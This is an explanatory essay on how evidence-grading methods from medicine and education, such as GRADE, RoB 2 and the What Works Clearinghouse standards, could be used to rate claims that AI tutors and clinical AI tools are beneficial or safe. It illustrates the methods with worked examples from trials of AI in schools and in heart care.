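# Evidence standards for claims that an AI system is safe or beneficial

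## What evidence grading is and which AI claims it could apply to

Evidence grading is the practice of rating how far people can trust the studies on a question. Medicine uses it most. A panel that wants to know whether a drug prevents strokes gathers every study it can find, looks for weaknesses in them, and gives the whole body of evidence a single rating for that outcome. GRADE, the most widely used system in medicine, rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low, based on how confident one can be that the true effect lies in the range the studies suggest. Education has schemes with a similar purpose. Like drug companies and textbook publishers, AI developers claim that their products help people or do them no serious harm, but hardly anyone rates the evidence for AI developers' claims in this way.

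A company might claim that pupils who practise with its AI tutor learn more mathematics, and a developer might claim that its general-purpose model will not give a novice meaningful help in making a biological weapon. The obvious evidence for the first claim is a comparison between pupils who had the tutor and similar pupils who did not. It is much less obvious what observation would settle the second. Even if the model refuses ten thousand requests for dangerous instructions in testing, somebody with a cleverer request may still succeed the day after release.

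### Some research terms

The tutor is the easier case and can illustrate most of the terms. In a randomised trial, a school district might take 400 pupils and randomly choose 200 to get the tutor, while the other 200, the control group, carry on with ordinary homework. Random assignment puts roughly equal numbers of keen pupils and pupils with good teachers in each group, so a later difference in scores must come from the tutor, luck, or a fault in how the researchers ran the trial. In an observational study, researchers compare pupils who chose to use the tutor with pupils who did not, without assigning anyone to either group. Such studies are cheaper, often far larger, and sometimes the only feasible option, but pupils who volunteer for extra practice might have improved anyway.

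Now suppose the tutor group averages 66 out of 100 on the final test and the control group 63. Whether three points is a lot depends on how widely the scores spread. A standardised effect size divides the difference by the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. If that is 15 points:

$$d = \frac{66 - 63}{15} = 0.2$$

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.2 means the average tutored pupil scores higher than about 58% of the control group, compared with 50% if tutoring had no effect. Dividing the difference in average scores by the spread of scores lets researchers compare trials that used different tests, but it also makes the same three-point gain look bigger in a class where everyone scores about the same.

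Another random split of the same pupils would have given a somewhat different answer, and a confidence interval shows roughly how different. Here the 95% interval runs from just above zero to about 0.4, so the result is compatible with a tutor that has almost no effect and with one that helps substantially. Strictly, the 95% describes the method. If researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true effect. Testing four times as many pupils would halve the interval's width, but it would not correct an unfair comparison, because the interval accounts only for chance.

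One trial rarely settles a question, so reviewers collect several. In a systematic review, they set the question, search plan and inclusion criteria in advance. They then search several databases, apply the criteria, and assess each study's risk of bias, the chance that its design or conduct pushed the result away from the truth. *Reviews, expert opinions, consensus statements, position papers, protocols, and evidence-based guidelines* describes these steps, in which two people usually select the studies so that the selection doesn't depend on one reviewer's preferences. If the studies are similar enough, the reviewers combine their results in a meta-analysis. The simplest kind is a weighted average that gives more weight to more precise studies. Suppose a second tutor trial, with only 50 pupils in each group, found an effect of 0.5. The first trial is four times the size and gets about four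 times the weight, so the pooled effect is (4 × 0.2 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.26, with an interval from about 0.08 to 0.44, which is narrower than either trial's own interval. If both trials overstated the tutor's effect, the average will overstate it too, while appearing more precise.

### Why medicine and education stopped relying on expert opinion

None of these tools was new when evidence-based medicine got its name. Zimerman (2013), in *Evidence-Based Medicine*, traces the movement to McMaster University in Ontario, where David Sackett ran the world's first department of clinical epidemiology and biostatistics and from 1978 taught doctors to look for flaws in studies. Gordon Guyatt, a younger colleague, coined the name around 1990. An anonymous working group launched the movement with an article in the medical journal JAMA in November 1992. The article argued against relying on authority, but Zimerman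 points out that its group signature gave it the authority of a consensus paper.

*Evidence-Based Medicine* (Evidence-Based Medicine Working Group, 1992) illustrates its argument with a 43-year-old man who has had his first seizure and wants to know the risk of another. In the old way, a senior doctor tells the junior one that the risk is high, without giving a number, and the man goes home in "a state of vague trepidation". In the new way, the junior doctor searches the literature, which takes half an hour and costs $2.68. She finds a sound study and tells him that the risk is between 43% and 51% in the first year, and would probably drop below 20% after 18 months without a seizure. The group wanted doctors to keep using experience and the study of how diseases work, but objected that doctors had treated these as sufficient, because a treatment that should work on biological grounds may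 not work in practice.

The group chose that tidy example itself. Stronger evidence against the experts had appeared in the same journal a few months earlier. In *A comparison of results of meta-analyses of randomized control trials*, Antman and colleagues (1992) took some thirty years of trials of heart attack treatments and redid the meta-analysis each time a new trial came out. They then compared what anyone could have known at each date with what review articles and textbooks were recommending. Rennie and Chalmers (2009) recount the results in the James Lind Library's *Systematic reviews of clinical trials*. After pooled trials could have shown that clot-dissolving drugs worked, it took another 13 years for more than half the experts to begin recommending them. Seven years after the trials had established that the treatment cut deaths by about a fifth (an odds ratio of 0.78, with a 95%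 interval from 0.69 to 0.90), 14 reviews still left it out or regarded it as experimental. Some experts meanwhile went on recommending drugs that did nothing for survival or might reduce it. The study covers a single condition, and Rennie is not a neutral source, because he had handled the paper as an editor at JAMA. But it directly compares expert opinion with the trial record, which few studies do. Finding and analysing all the trials had become too big a job for a person working from memory and a pile of reprints, and Antman and colleagues did not conclude that the experts were foolish. The Cochrane Collaboration, which prepares systematic reviews of health care and keeps them up to date, started in 1993 largely to do that job.

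The idea reached education a few years later, in response to a different complaint. In England, David Hargreaves called in a 1996 lecture for a teaching profession that worked from research. *Pedagogical Prophet?* (Jones, 2025) compares his vision with what happened. In the United States, the push came from the government. The Department of Education's *Strategic Plan 2002–2007* described education as a field that ran on "ideology and professional consensus" and was therefore "subject to fads". The department aimed for 75% of its new studies of cause and effect to use randomised designs, and it planned an online database of sound research, the What Works Clearinghouse, which opened in 2002. In a 2003 commentary in Education Week, representatives of three organisations recalled a parent who asked why a doctor could give research-based advice about cholesterol when the son's teachers could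 not name the research behind their advice on his speech impediment.

Medical experts had lost track of the trials in their field, while education had too few trials and relied on opinion instead. AI arguably has both problems to some degree, with more test results than any reader can keep up with and rather few studies of how the systems help or harm their users.

### Three kinds of claim about AI

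Claims about AI systems concern what a system can do (capability), what good it does people (benefit), or what harm it will not do (safety). Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction between capabilities, societal impacts and risks in *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers. People easily confuse these kinds of claims. One of the guide's examples is GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level science questions that experts with doctorates answer correctly only 65% of the time. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that a high score supports the claim that a system can answer hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, but largely fails to support a claim of general graduate-level reasoning. Both are claims about capability. The score has no direct bearing on whether a chemistry student learns more with the system's help, which is a question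 of benefit.

A single good demonstration is strong evidence for a modest capability claim, such as that a system can write a correct proof. Showing how reliably it does so takes more testing. The closest medical equivalent is probably the study of a diagnostic test, where the 1992 working group asked whether the patients ranged from mild to severe cases and whether someone had checked the results blind against a gold standard. A benefit claim needs a control group or a good substitute for one, because benefit depends on what the system is compared with. An AI tutor may beat ordinary homework but lose to a human tutor, or add nothing to the free chatbot that pupils already use. Medical grading fits this kind of claim most naturally. Safety claims are different because a claim that a system will not cause harm covers uses that nobody has tried yet.

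### The evidence people offer

| Evidence | What it consists of | Claims people usually support with it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | A fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which the model attempts on its own | Capability; also safety, when a low score on dangerous tasks counts as reassurance |
| Adversarial test, or red-teaming | Testers try to make the system misbehave or to get round its safeguards | Safety |
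| Uplift study | An experiment that compares what people achieve with and without the system | Benefit; also safety, when the task is a dangerous one |
| Survey | Users or experts report their experience or opinion | Benefit, and sometimes safety |
| Usage data | Logs of what people do with the system | Benefit and safety |
| Incident data | Records of harm or near misses after release | Safety |
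| System card | The report that a developer publishes with a model, with results from several of the rows above | Capability and safety, less often benefit |

Of these, only the uplift study has a comparison group by definition, which makes it the closest to a clinical trial. The system card compiles other evidence, often with gaps. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) criticises published cards for giving little or no information about training data, so that readers cannot check the developer's claims, and for describing the model but not the security controls around it.

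Lists of evidence types are common. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a guide to building structured safety arguments, known as safety cases, divides evidence into seven categories: empirical, comparative, risk-based, expert-derived, formal, operational and mechanistic. Sorting evidence by type is useful, but it does not establish how much a clean red-team result should count against a worrying survey, or against a year without a reported incident. Better reporting does not establish this either. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed standard format for presenting test results, warns that developers may pass off a complete report as a sign of a good test, when completeness measures only how fully the test was documented.

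Without a common scale, the same test results can produce different scores for the same model. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le et al., 2026) presents a public index of risk evidence for 18 models that lets users choose how to combine the results. Switching from the average to the worst case lowered the models' scores by 14 to 37 points. Someone who sees only one of those scores has unknowingly accepted somebody else's decision about what matters.

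A few researchers have started trying to apply existing evidence scales to AI or to build their own. *AgentStripes* (2026) rates AI agents on 40 capabilities from 0 to 3 and separately grades the evidence for each rating on a scale from E0 to E5b. A strong safeguard that appears only in the developer's documentation scores 3 at level E1. Code that shows the safeguard raises the evidence to E2, and higher levels generally require running the system. Evidence grading in medicine similarly separates the size of an effect from the certainty about it. But the *AgentStripes* scale grades the evidence for a feature of one product, not a body of studies about what happens to people.

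*Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026), a review of ways to send each task to a suitable model, adapts GRADE's five grounds for doubting a body of evidence to machine-learning research. The reviewers rated every claim that one family of methods outperforms another as low or very low certainty. They started all such claims at low because the studies were observational and the researchers who ran them had picked their own baselines for comparison, so the claims had little chance of a higher rating. The review shows that this kind of grading can be done for AI research, but not that two independent teams would reach the same ratings. The claims were also about performance rather than benefit or safety.

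AI researchers could borrow evidence scales from medicine and education, which have already met many of the ways a favourable study can mislead and have written down what to look for. But these scales may not suit some AI claims, because they were built for treatments whose effects researchers can wait for and count, and nobody wants to wait for some of the harms people fear from AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) accordingly counts modelling, simulation and historical comparison as evidence alongside observed harm. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that where evidence is thin, the first aim of regulation should be to produce some, for instance by making developers register their most advanced models and document what they know about them.

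## How medicine and education grade a body of evidence

By 2000 medicine had a confusing number of systems for grading evidence, and many of them conflated how far to trust the studies with how strongly to recommend the treatment. An informal working group formed that year to address the problem and developed GRADE. The *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) describes the full procedure, and Gordon Guyatt and colleagues published a simplified version, Core GRADE, in 2025. Education instead adopted numerical rules for judging single studies and, later, evidence tiers written into federal law.

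### GRADE step by step

Reviewers start with a question that specifies the population, the intervention, the comparison and the outcome. For example, they can grade the evidence on whether 14-year-olds who practise algebra with a particular AI tutor for a term score higher on an unaided exam than those who practise from a textbook, whereas "Does AI help pupils?" is too vague a question to grade evidence on.

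A panel writing a guideline then lists the benefits and harms that matter to the people affected, and marks each as critical or as important but not critical. For the tutor, the exam score would be critical, and perhaps also any loss in what pupils can do without help. Enjoyment might be important but not critical. Without this step, the panel would end up grading whatever researchers had found easiest to measure.

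Reviewers rate the evidence for each outcome separately, because the same trials can provide reliable evidence on one outcome and weak evidence on another. For example, if the staff who record results know which patients got the drug, that may bias their assessment of a patient's quality of life, but it will hardly affect their count of deaths.

Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies at low. In *Core GRADE 4*, Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025) justify the low start by the risk of confounding, because people who choose a treatment differ from people who don't, and statistical adjustment may not remove all the differences. Reviewers who use ROBINS-I, a detailed tool for judging bias in observational studies, start at high instead, because the tool already covers confounding and a low start would count it twice. They usually lower the rating by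 two levels for confounding later, so both approaches should give the same final rating.

A study needs no control group to show that a procedure causes harm if that harm rarely occurs without the procedure. Bowels very rarely bleed or perforate by themselves in any given month, so Guyatt and colleagues accept a study of colonoscopies in more than 97,000 outpatients as high-certainty evidence of harm. The study found 1.64 cases of bleeding and 0.85 perforations per 1,000 procedures. Few of the harms people attribute to AI are as easy to trace, since a chatbot user who becomes depressed might have become depressed anyway.

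From the starting level, reviewers consider five reasons to go down.

| Reason to rate down | What reviewers look for | How it might arise with the tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Faults in design or conduct that could have pushed results away from the truth | Struggling pupils in the tutor group skip the final test |
| Inconsistency | Results that differ between studies for no known reason | One district finds a large gain and another a loss |
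| Indirectness | A mismatch between what researchers studied and what the question asks | The trial used an older model, or measured practice scores |
| Imprecision | Few participants or events, and a wide confidence interval | The interval runs from no effect to a substantial one |
| Publication bias | Signs that unfavourable studies are missing | Every trial is small and the tutor's maker paid for it |

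Under Cochrane's *Assessing the certainty of evidence* (2021), a serious concern lowers the certainty rating by one level and a very serious one lowers it by two. Several minor doubts can together lower it by one level, and the lowest rating is very low. Randomised trials with two serious problems are therefore rated low. A very low rating means that the true effect is likely to be substantially different from the estimate, according to the guidance *Assessing certainty of evidence* from NHMRC, Australia's medical research council.

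Most bodies of evidence mix sound studies with weak ones, so Guyatt and colleagues look at how much each kind contributes to the pooled result. If studies at high risk of bias carry most of the weight, reviewers normally rate the evidence down. Guyatt and colleagues suggest a cut-off somewhere between 55% and 65%. Below that, reviewers check whether the weak studies and the sound ones agree. In nine trials of steroids for pneumonia, the six at high risk of bias suggested that treatment shortened hospital stays by 4.4 days, and the three at low risk suggested one day. The reviewers relied on those three and did not rate the evidence down. If the two groups had agreed, the reviewers would have used all nine trials and still not rated the evidence down, because a risk of bias does not always lead to actual bias.

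Reviewers can also rate observational evidence up, mainly for a large effect, provided it has no serious flaws beyond its design. They consider adding one level if the relative risk (the risk in one group divided by the risk in the other) is above 2 or below 0.5, and two levels if it is above 5 or below 0.2. Modelling studies have found that confounding alone is unlikely to produce effects that big. The odds of sudden infant death were about 4.5 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for babies who slept on their backs, which justifies adding one level.

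A second reason is a dose-response gradient, where more of the treatment brings more of the effect. Such a gradient can mislead. Several studies found that pancreatic cancer was more common the more coffee people drank, but this was because heavy coffee drinkers also smoked more. The third reason applies when the likely confounding would work against the observed result. If mostly struggling pupils chose the tutor and they still overtook the others, the true benefit is probably larger than it looks. Core GRADE includes only the first two reasons.

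The reviewers finish by filling in a summary-of-findings table. Cochrane allows up to seven rows, one per outcome. Each row gives the number of patients, the relative effect, the absolute effect, the rating of the evidence and the reasons for that rating. Including the absolute effect guards against the common trick of making a small benefit look large by reporting only the relative effect. For example, a treatment that halves a risk may have cut it from two in a thousand to one in a thousand.

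GRADE rates the certainty of evidence separately from the strength of a recommendation, which Schünemann and colleagues call its defining feature. In one of their examples, several randomised trials give high-certainty evidence that adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy prolongs life in a form of advanced lung cancer. But the gain is a few months, the side effects are considerable, and patients differ on whether the treatment is worthwhile, so a panel may recommend it only weakly. A panel may also make a strong recommendation on low-certainty evidence, for instance when the patient will probably die otherwise. Similarly, a school board could be quite sure that an AI tutor adds two points to exam scores and still decide against buying it.

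### A worked case: AI in heart care

Ong, Ang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*, applied GRADE to randomised trials of AI for heart disease, stroke and their risk factors. Their search returned 12,217 records, and they kept 31 trials with almost 1.7 million patients. A single British trial of AI stethoscopes accounted for 92% of those patients.

Of the 31 trials, 22 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome, but most of those outcomes were steps in care, such as how fast staff could capture an ultrasound image. Only three trials measured death, a new vascular event or the return of the disease as their main outcome. Ong and colleagues judged seven trials to be at low risk of bias. In most of the 31, staff and patients knew who was getting the AI.

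The reviewers pooled results from 11 trials and rated the evidence for seven outcomes, starting each rating at high. Relative risks above 1 mean the outcome was more common with AI.

| Outcome | Trials (patients) | Result with AI (95% interval) | Certainty | Reasons for rating down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major cardiovascular events | 3 (23,218) | Relative risk 0.74 (0.58 to 0.96) | Low | Risk of bias, imprecision |
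| Systolic blood pressure | 3 (621) | 3.18 mm Hg lower (5.50 to 0.86 lower) | Low | Risk of bias, imprecision |
| Diastolic blood pressure | 3 (621) | 1.30 mm Hg lower (3.96 lower to 1.37 higher) | Low | Risk of bias, imprecision |
| Body mass index | 2 (559) | 0.02 higher (0.52 lower to 0.57 higher) | Low | Risk of bias, indirectness |
| Heart failure diagnoses | 4 (1,590,642) | Relative risk 1.22 (0.70 to 2.14) | Low | Risk of bias, indirectness |
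| Use of heart ultrasound | 2 (36,272) | Relative risk 1.03 (0.69 to 1.53) | Very low | Risk of bias, indirectness, imprecision |
| Atrial fibrillation diagnoses | 2 (2,373) | Relative risk 1.27 (0.49 to 3.28) | Very low | Risk of bias, indirectness, imprecision |

The first row covers major events, the outcome patients would care about most, which include heart attacks, procedures to reopen arteries and deaths. About 11 fewer patients in every 1,000 had a major event when doctors used AI that interprets scans. The interval runs from a 4% to a 42% reduction. The reviewers lowered the grade one level for imprecision because the interval crosses their 25% threshold, and another level because of possible selective reporting and departures from the planned treatment.

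I² and similar statistics show no disagreement among these three trials, but the pooled result loses statistical significance if any one of them is left out. A Chinese stroke trial supplied more than nine-tenths of the patients, while the other two trials tested software that estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries. A low grade for this evidence seems about right.

The heart failure rating is harder to defend. The review's table attributes a relative risk of 1.36 to four trials, but according to the text, that figure comes from three trials, after the reviewers dropped the stethoscope study. The relative risk for all four is 1.22. The four trials' results vary far more than chance would explain, with an I² of 90%, but the reviewers did not downgrade the rating for inconsistency. They also did not downgrade it for imprecision, although the four-trial interval is wider than the one that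 led them to lower the heart ultrasound rating by a level. Either downgrade would have reduced the heart failure rating to very low.

The rating for blood pressure is also open to doubt. The reviewers marked body mass index down because it is a surrogate outcome, a stand-in for the illness that doctors want to prevent. They did not mark blood pressure down for this, though it matters mostly because it predicts strokes and heart attacks. GRADE leaves a good deal to judgement, as its designers admit, but reviewers print their reasons next to each rating, so an outsider can see when one is missing.

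The table has no row for death on its own because the reviewers rated only pooled outcomes. It therefore leaves out a result from a Taiwanese trial with 15,965 hospital patients, in which an AI that read heart tracings and alerted doctors reduced deaths within 90 days (hazard ratio 0.83, with an interval from 0.70 to 0.99). The table also has no row for harm from the AI itself, such as missed disease or needless treatment. The reviewers did not formally assess publication bias because there were so few trials per outcome.

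### Grading machine-learning research

GRADE was designed for evidence such as heart trials. *Not Every Input Needs Everything*, a November 2026 review, adapted the scale to machine learning. It separates descriptive findings about what its 2,289 studies contain from findings that one family of methods outperforms another.

Descriptive findings start with a rating of high. The reviewers found that most routers pick one option instead of blending several, and they lowered this finding one level to moderate for indirectness. They lowered the rating of their account of which failures occur in which kinds of system to low, partly because many studies mentioned failures without measuring them.

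According to the review's methods section, comparisons of performance start at low, but according to the caption of its ratings table, everything starts at high. The ratings fit the caption better. The reviewers had two concerns about the best-supported comparison, risk of bias and indirectness, and rated it low, which is two levels below high. If it had started at low, two deductions would have brought it to very low.

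Medicine has long had a convention for how high to rate a body of evidence at the start, but machine learning has none. A benchmark comparison resembles an experiment because the researchers control which system attempts which task, which is a reason to start with a high rating. But they also choose the baseline and may tune their own method more carefully. Starting with a low rating treats a self-chosen baseline much as GRADE treats self-selected patients. This seems the safer default until someone shows that other people usually get similar results when they repeat such comparisons.

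### How education judges a single study

The US Department of Education's What Works Clearinghouse rates each study individually as meeting its standards without reservations, meeting them with reservations, or not meeting them. Much of the rating depends on two numerical tests. The first concerns attrition, the loss of participants before the final measurement.

Suppose that in the trial with 400 pupils, 30 of the 200 with the tutor and 10 of the 200 without it miss the final test. The overall loss is 10%, and the two groups' loss rates differ by ten percentage points. At that overall loss, the Clearinghouse's stricter boundary allows a difference of about six points and its looser one about eleven, so the trial fails the first and narrowly passes the second. Reviewers use the looser boundary when pupils' reasons for dropping out probably have little to do with the programme. Both boundaries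 tighten as the overall loss rises, to about four and eight points at 30%.

A trial that loses too many pupils can still pass with reservations if the remaining groups were alike at the start. Quasi-experiments, which compare groups not assigned at random, generally must meet the same requirement and can earn no higher rating. Groups count as equivalent if their starting scores differ by no more than 0.05 standard deviations. If the difference is between 0.05 and 0.25, the researchers must adjust for it statistically. If it is above 0.25, the study fails. On the tutor's test, where a standard deviation is 15 points, these limits are 0.75 and 3.75 points.

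These cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary, but two reviewers with the same data should reach the same answer, which GRADE can't guarantee. Reviewers can use them to judge whether the comparison was fair, but not whether the outcome was worth measuring.

In February 2025 the Trump administration cancelled dozens of research contracts at the institute that runs the Clearinghouse, and in March the department dismissed most of the institute's staff. In June the department told a court that it would restore a contract to operate the Clearinghouse's website but did not plan to restore the contracts for producing new material. The published standards remain available.

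### The evidence on AI in schools

A Stanford team used the Clearinghouse handbook as guidance, without issuing formal ratings, for *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026). The team began with 818 papers on AI relevant to schools, most of them preprints. A language model screened 103 of these in detail, and 61 passed on methods. Researchers then read the promising papers and kept 20. The team dropped two of the model's eight checks on methods because the model had applied them too harshly.

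Fourteen of the 20 studies concern students' own use of AI, and none of those took place in an American school. Most found that students do better while they have the AI. Whether they still do better once it is taken away is less clear. In an experiment with about 1,000 Turkish high-school students, those who practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did better during practice but then scored 17% lower on an unaided exam than students who had practised without one. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided this loss but did not raise exam scores. American university students who had an AI tutor in a mathematics course got better homework marks but no better exam results. But in Brazil, AI feedback on practice essays raised students' scores on a high-stakes writing exam.

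The results for teachers are more consistently favourable. In a trial with 259 science teachers in England, those using ChatGPT saved about 25 minutes a week on lesson preparation, and experts who did not know which lessons had involved AI saw no difference in quality. In a trial of Tutor CoPilot, which suggests replies for human tutors to use during a session, students whose tutors had access to it were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and 9 points more likely if their tutor had a low rating. Susanna Loeb co-wrote both the paper on that trial and the Stanford review.

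Fesler and colleagues did not give each outcome a certainty rating, so they treat the 20 studies as equals. Under the same standard, they included one study that followed roughly 19,000 Brazilian students for a school year and another that gave 65 trainee teachers in Germany five minutes with a chatbot and asked how well it had supported their thinking.

If a GRADE panel asked whether chatbots improve unaided exam results in American high schools, the randomised evidence would start at high certainty. The panel would probably lower it one level for indirectness, because the students were in other countries or at university, and another for inconsistency, unless differences in design explained the mixed results. Losing both levels would leave the evidence at low certainty. Evidence on savings in teachers' preparation time would need a separate rating, which might well be higher.

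### Federal tiers

School administrators seldom have time for any of this. The Every Student Succeeds Act, the main US law on federal funding for schools, provides a simpler system that sorts programmes into four tiers, mainly by the design of the best study supporting each one.

Government Technology's *Study Finds Most Common Ed-Tech Tools Not Backed by Evidence* reports on 150 tools commonly used in schools. Instructure, an education technology company, and InnovateEDU, a nonprofit, identified the tools using browser data from August to December 2025 and checked them against the tiers. The list covers classroom technology in general, not only AI.

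| Tier | What the law asks for | Education tools at this level |
|---|---|---|
| I, strong | At least one well-run randomised trial with a significant positive result | 2% |
| II, moderate | At least one well-run quasi-experiment with such a result | 5% |
| III, promising | At least one well-run correlational study with such a result, adjusted for differences between users and non-users | 14% |
| IV, demonstrates a rationale | A research-based reason to expect a benefit, plus efforts to study the effects | 19% |
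| None | | 60% |

The top tier also requires a study with at least 350 participants. Only 2% of the consumer products that schools use, such as general-purpose apps, reached any tier.

Forty percent of the education tools have evidence that aligns with federal law, but nearly half of those are in the fourth tier, which requires no results. A maker can qualify with a sensible rationale and a study that is planned or under way. That is a reasonable way to let schools try new things, but it means a tool can be called "evidence-based" before any study has shown that it works.

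### What ratings and tiers reveal and hide

The stroke trial from the heart review shows how much the two methods can differ. It randomised hospitals treating more than 21,000 patients and found significantly fewer new vascular events among those whose doctors had AI support. If medicine used the education tiers, and the trial passed the checks on its conduct, the AI product would be in the top tier. Under GRADE, the pooled evidence from this trial and two smaller ones was rated low certainty.

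The methods measure different things. A tier shows that at least one study of a certain design supports a product, which is easy to check and hard to dispute. It does not show how large the benefit was or which outcome improved. It can also hide disappointing studies. A product with one positive trial and three that found no effect keeps its tier, because only strong negative evidence counts against it. An AI product's tier may also rest on a trial of a model the company has since replaced.

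GRADE makes those problems visible, but reviewers have to find every study, pool the results and defend their judgements, which takes time. When Ong and colleagues published in August 2026, some of the systems in the trials they reviewed were already out of date. The one-word ratings also leave out important differences in the evidence. Heart failure diagnoses and major cardiovascular events were both rated low, although the first rating was based on about 1.6 million patients and a surrogate outcome, and the second on far fewer patients and an outcome that matters in itself. A hospital deciding what to buy therefore needs the reasons as well as the rating. Every outcome in the review was rated low or very low, so the ratings alone give a hospital little help in choosing between uses of AI.

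## Risk of bias in trials and tests of AI systems

Every outcome in the heart review lost at least one level for risk of bias, the first of GRADE's five reasons to rate evidence down. Reviewers assess that risk study by study, usually with a published list of questions. For randomised trials, the usual list is RoB 2, the 2019 version of Cochrane's tool. It was designed for medical treatments, but nearly all of it also applies to trials of an AI tutor.

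### How reviewers judge a trial

In *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial*, Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2024) tell reviewers to assess one numerical result at a time, much as GRADE rates each outcome separately. For each result, the reviewer answers signalling questions about fairly factual details, such as whether the people enrolling pupils could find out which group the next pupil would join. The possible answers are yes, probably yes, probably no, no and no information.

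The questions fall into five domains, each covering one way bias can enter. An algorithm uses the answers in each domain to propose a judgement of low risk, some concerns or high risk, which the reviewer can override with a written reason. The overall judgement is the worst of the five, because averaging them could hide a fatal flaw in one domain. A result with some concerns in several domains can also be judged high risk overall if those concerns together substantially lower confidence in it.

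Reviewers may also record the likely direction of the bias, for instance towards the new treatment or towards finding no difference. They leave this blank if they have no clear reason to choose a direction.

### Five ways a tutor trial can go wrong

*Revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2019) lists the questions and explains how to answer them. The imaginary trial with 400 pupils could fail in any of the five domains.

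The randomisation may be faulty. If a school assigns every second pupil on the register to an AI tutor, anyone can predict the next assignment, so the method is not random under RoB 2. A teacher who wants the tutor to succeed might enrol a keen pupil when a tutor place comes up and hold back a struggling one. Researchers can prevent this by concealing each pupil's assignment until that pupil has enrolled, which is possible in any trial, even one where everybody later knows which pupils have the tutor.

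The second domain covers departures from the planned treatment. For example, pupils in the control group who feel unlucky to have missed out may seek out a chatbot themselves.

The third domain is missing data. The imaginary trial narrowly passed the What Works Clearinghouse's looser boundary for attrition, but it would probably do worse under RoB 2. For a test score, data from 95% of participants will often be enough, and this trial has 90%. It also lost 30 tutored pupils but only 10 others, which suggests that pupils who were doing badly stayed away. Unless the researchers could show that the missing pupils made little difference, this domain alone would put the result at high risk of bias.

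The way researchers measure the outcome can also bias a trial. Teachers who know which pupils had the tutor may mark those pupils' essays more generously, while a computer-marked algebra exam leaves little room for that. When pupils report how much they have learned, they are the assessors, so the assessment is blind only if they don't know which group they are in. RoB 2 deliberately doesn't cover whether the outcome was a sensible choice, so a trial that measured only practice scores could still be rated at low risk of bias.

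Finally, researchers may choose which result to report after seeing them all. Suppose they test algebra, geometry and confidence at six and twelve weeks. If the tutor has no effect and the six results are independent, the chance that at least one is statistically significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. Reviewers look for an analysis plan that the researchers finalised before seeing the outcomes by group. Higgins and colleagues mention vested interests as a motive for selective reporting, although RoB 2 has no separate domain for funding.

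### Problems that AI trials share

Drug trials can use dummy pills to hide who gets the treatment, but pupils will almost always notice that they have an AI tutor. In trials by the research group METR, software developers also knew on which tasks they could use AI. Under RoB 2, this awareness doesn't by itself mean a trial is at high risk of bias. Reviewers also ask whether it led people to depart from the trial's plan and whether it could have affected the measurement of outcomes. They can therefore still judge a trial low-risk if its exam is marked blindly. That seems slightly generous for AI, because pupils who are excited about a new tool may work harder for a few weeks, and blind marking can't separate the effect of the excitement from the effect of the tool. Giving the control group a plainer chatbot would help, but the trial would then compare two chatbots rather than AI with no AI.

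Controls who use AI anyway are a harder problem. Suppose the tutor adds three points compared with no AI, and 40% of the control pupils get the same benefit from a free chatbot. The trial will show a difference of about 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 points. Whether that is biased depends on the question. It is too low as an estimate of the tutor's effect compared with no AI, but it is the right figure for a school that wants to know what it would gain by buying the tutor when its pupils have free chatbots at home. RoB 2 reviewers assessing the effect of being assigned the tutor would also not object to chatbot use that would have happened outside the trial.

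A bias towards no effect makes harms harder to find, even though researchers sometimes regard it as the safe kind because it also makes benefits harder to find. For example, if AI tutoring weakens what pupils can do unaided, control pupils who use chatbots will lose some of the same skill, and the tutor will look less harmful than it is. Dropping those pupils from the analysis doesn't solve the problem, because they may have been the keenest or the ones struggling the most. Higgins and colleagues consider such an analysis inappropriate.

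The model may also change during the trial. Over a school year, pupils could use several versions under one product name. The comparison stays fair because both groups are studied over the same months, but the result is an average over versions that the researchers may be unable to tell apart. RoB 2 has no question about this. A useful question to add would be whether the researchers fixed the version, or at least recorded which one each pupil used and when.

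### Studies without random assignment

Many studies of AI do not assign people at random. Cochrane recommends using ROBINS-I to assess the risk of bias in these studies. In *Assessing risk of bias in a non-randomized study*, Sterne, Hernán and colleagues ask reviewers to begin by describing a target trial, the hypothetical randomised trial that would compare the same options in the same people. Reviewers also name the important confounders in advance. For pupils who choose whether to use a tutor, these might be earlier marks, motivation and help at home.

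ROBINS-I replaces RoB 2's randomisation domain with domains for confounding, how people entered the study, and how researchers decided who had received the treatment. The other four domains resemble RoB 2's. The possible ratings are low, moderate, serious and critical, with critical reserved for studies too flawed to be useful evidence.

According to Cochrane's *Version 2 of the ROBINS-I tool*, the tool now covers bias from immortal time, which the 2016 version omitted. An AI study could easily have this bias. Suppose researchers count pupils as users of an AI tutor only if they completed ten weekly sessions, then compare the dropout rates of users and non-users. Pupils who left the course in the first ten weeks could not have become users, so the tutor will seem to reduce dropout even if it has no effect.

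In *Conversational AI in Cognitive and Social Training for People with Dementia*, Chan, Ng and Liu (2026) applied RoB 2 and the 2016 version of ROBINS-I to 40 studies of chatbots and talking robots. The users were people with dementia or milder cognitive impairment, and their carers. Only eight of the studies were randomised trials. In three of these, every outcome raised some concerns, mostly because participants knew which intervention they were getting. The other five each had at least one outcome at high risk of bias, usually because of selective reporting or the way the researchers measured the outcome. No outcome in any trial was rated low risk. Of the 32 non-randomised studies, Chan and colleagues rated seven at moderate risk of bias, 19 at serious risk and six at critical risk.

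The trial ratings may be slightly too harsh. Chan and colleagues counted any outcome with "some concerns" in two or more domains as high risk. Under RoB 2, the reviewer must also judge that these concerns substantially lower confidence in the result. Relaxing the rule would still not make any outcome low risk.

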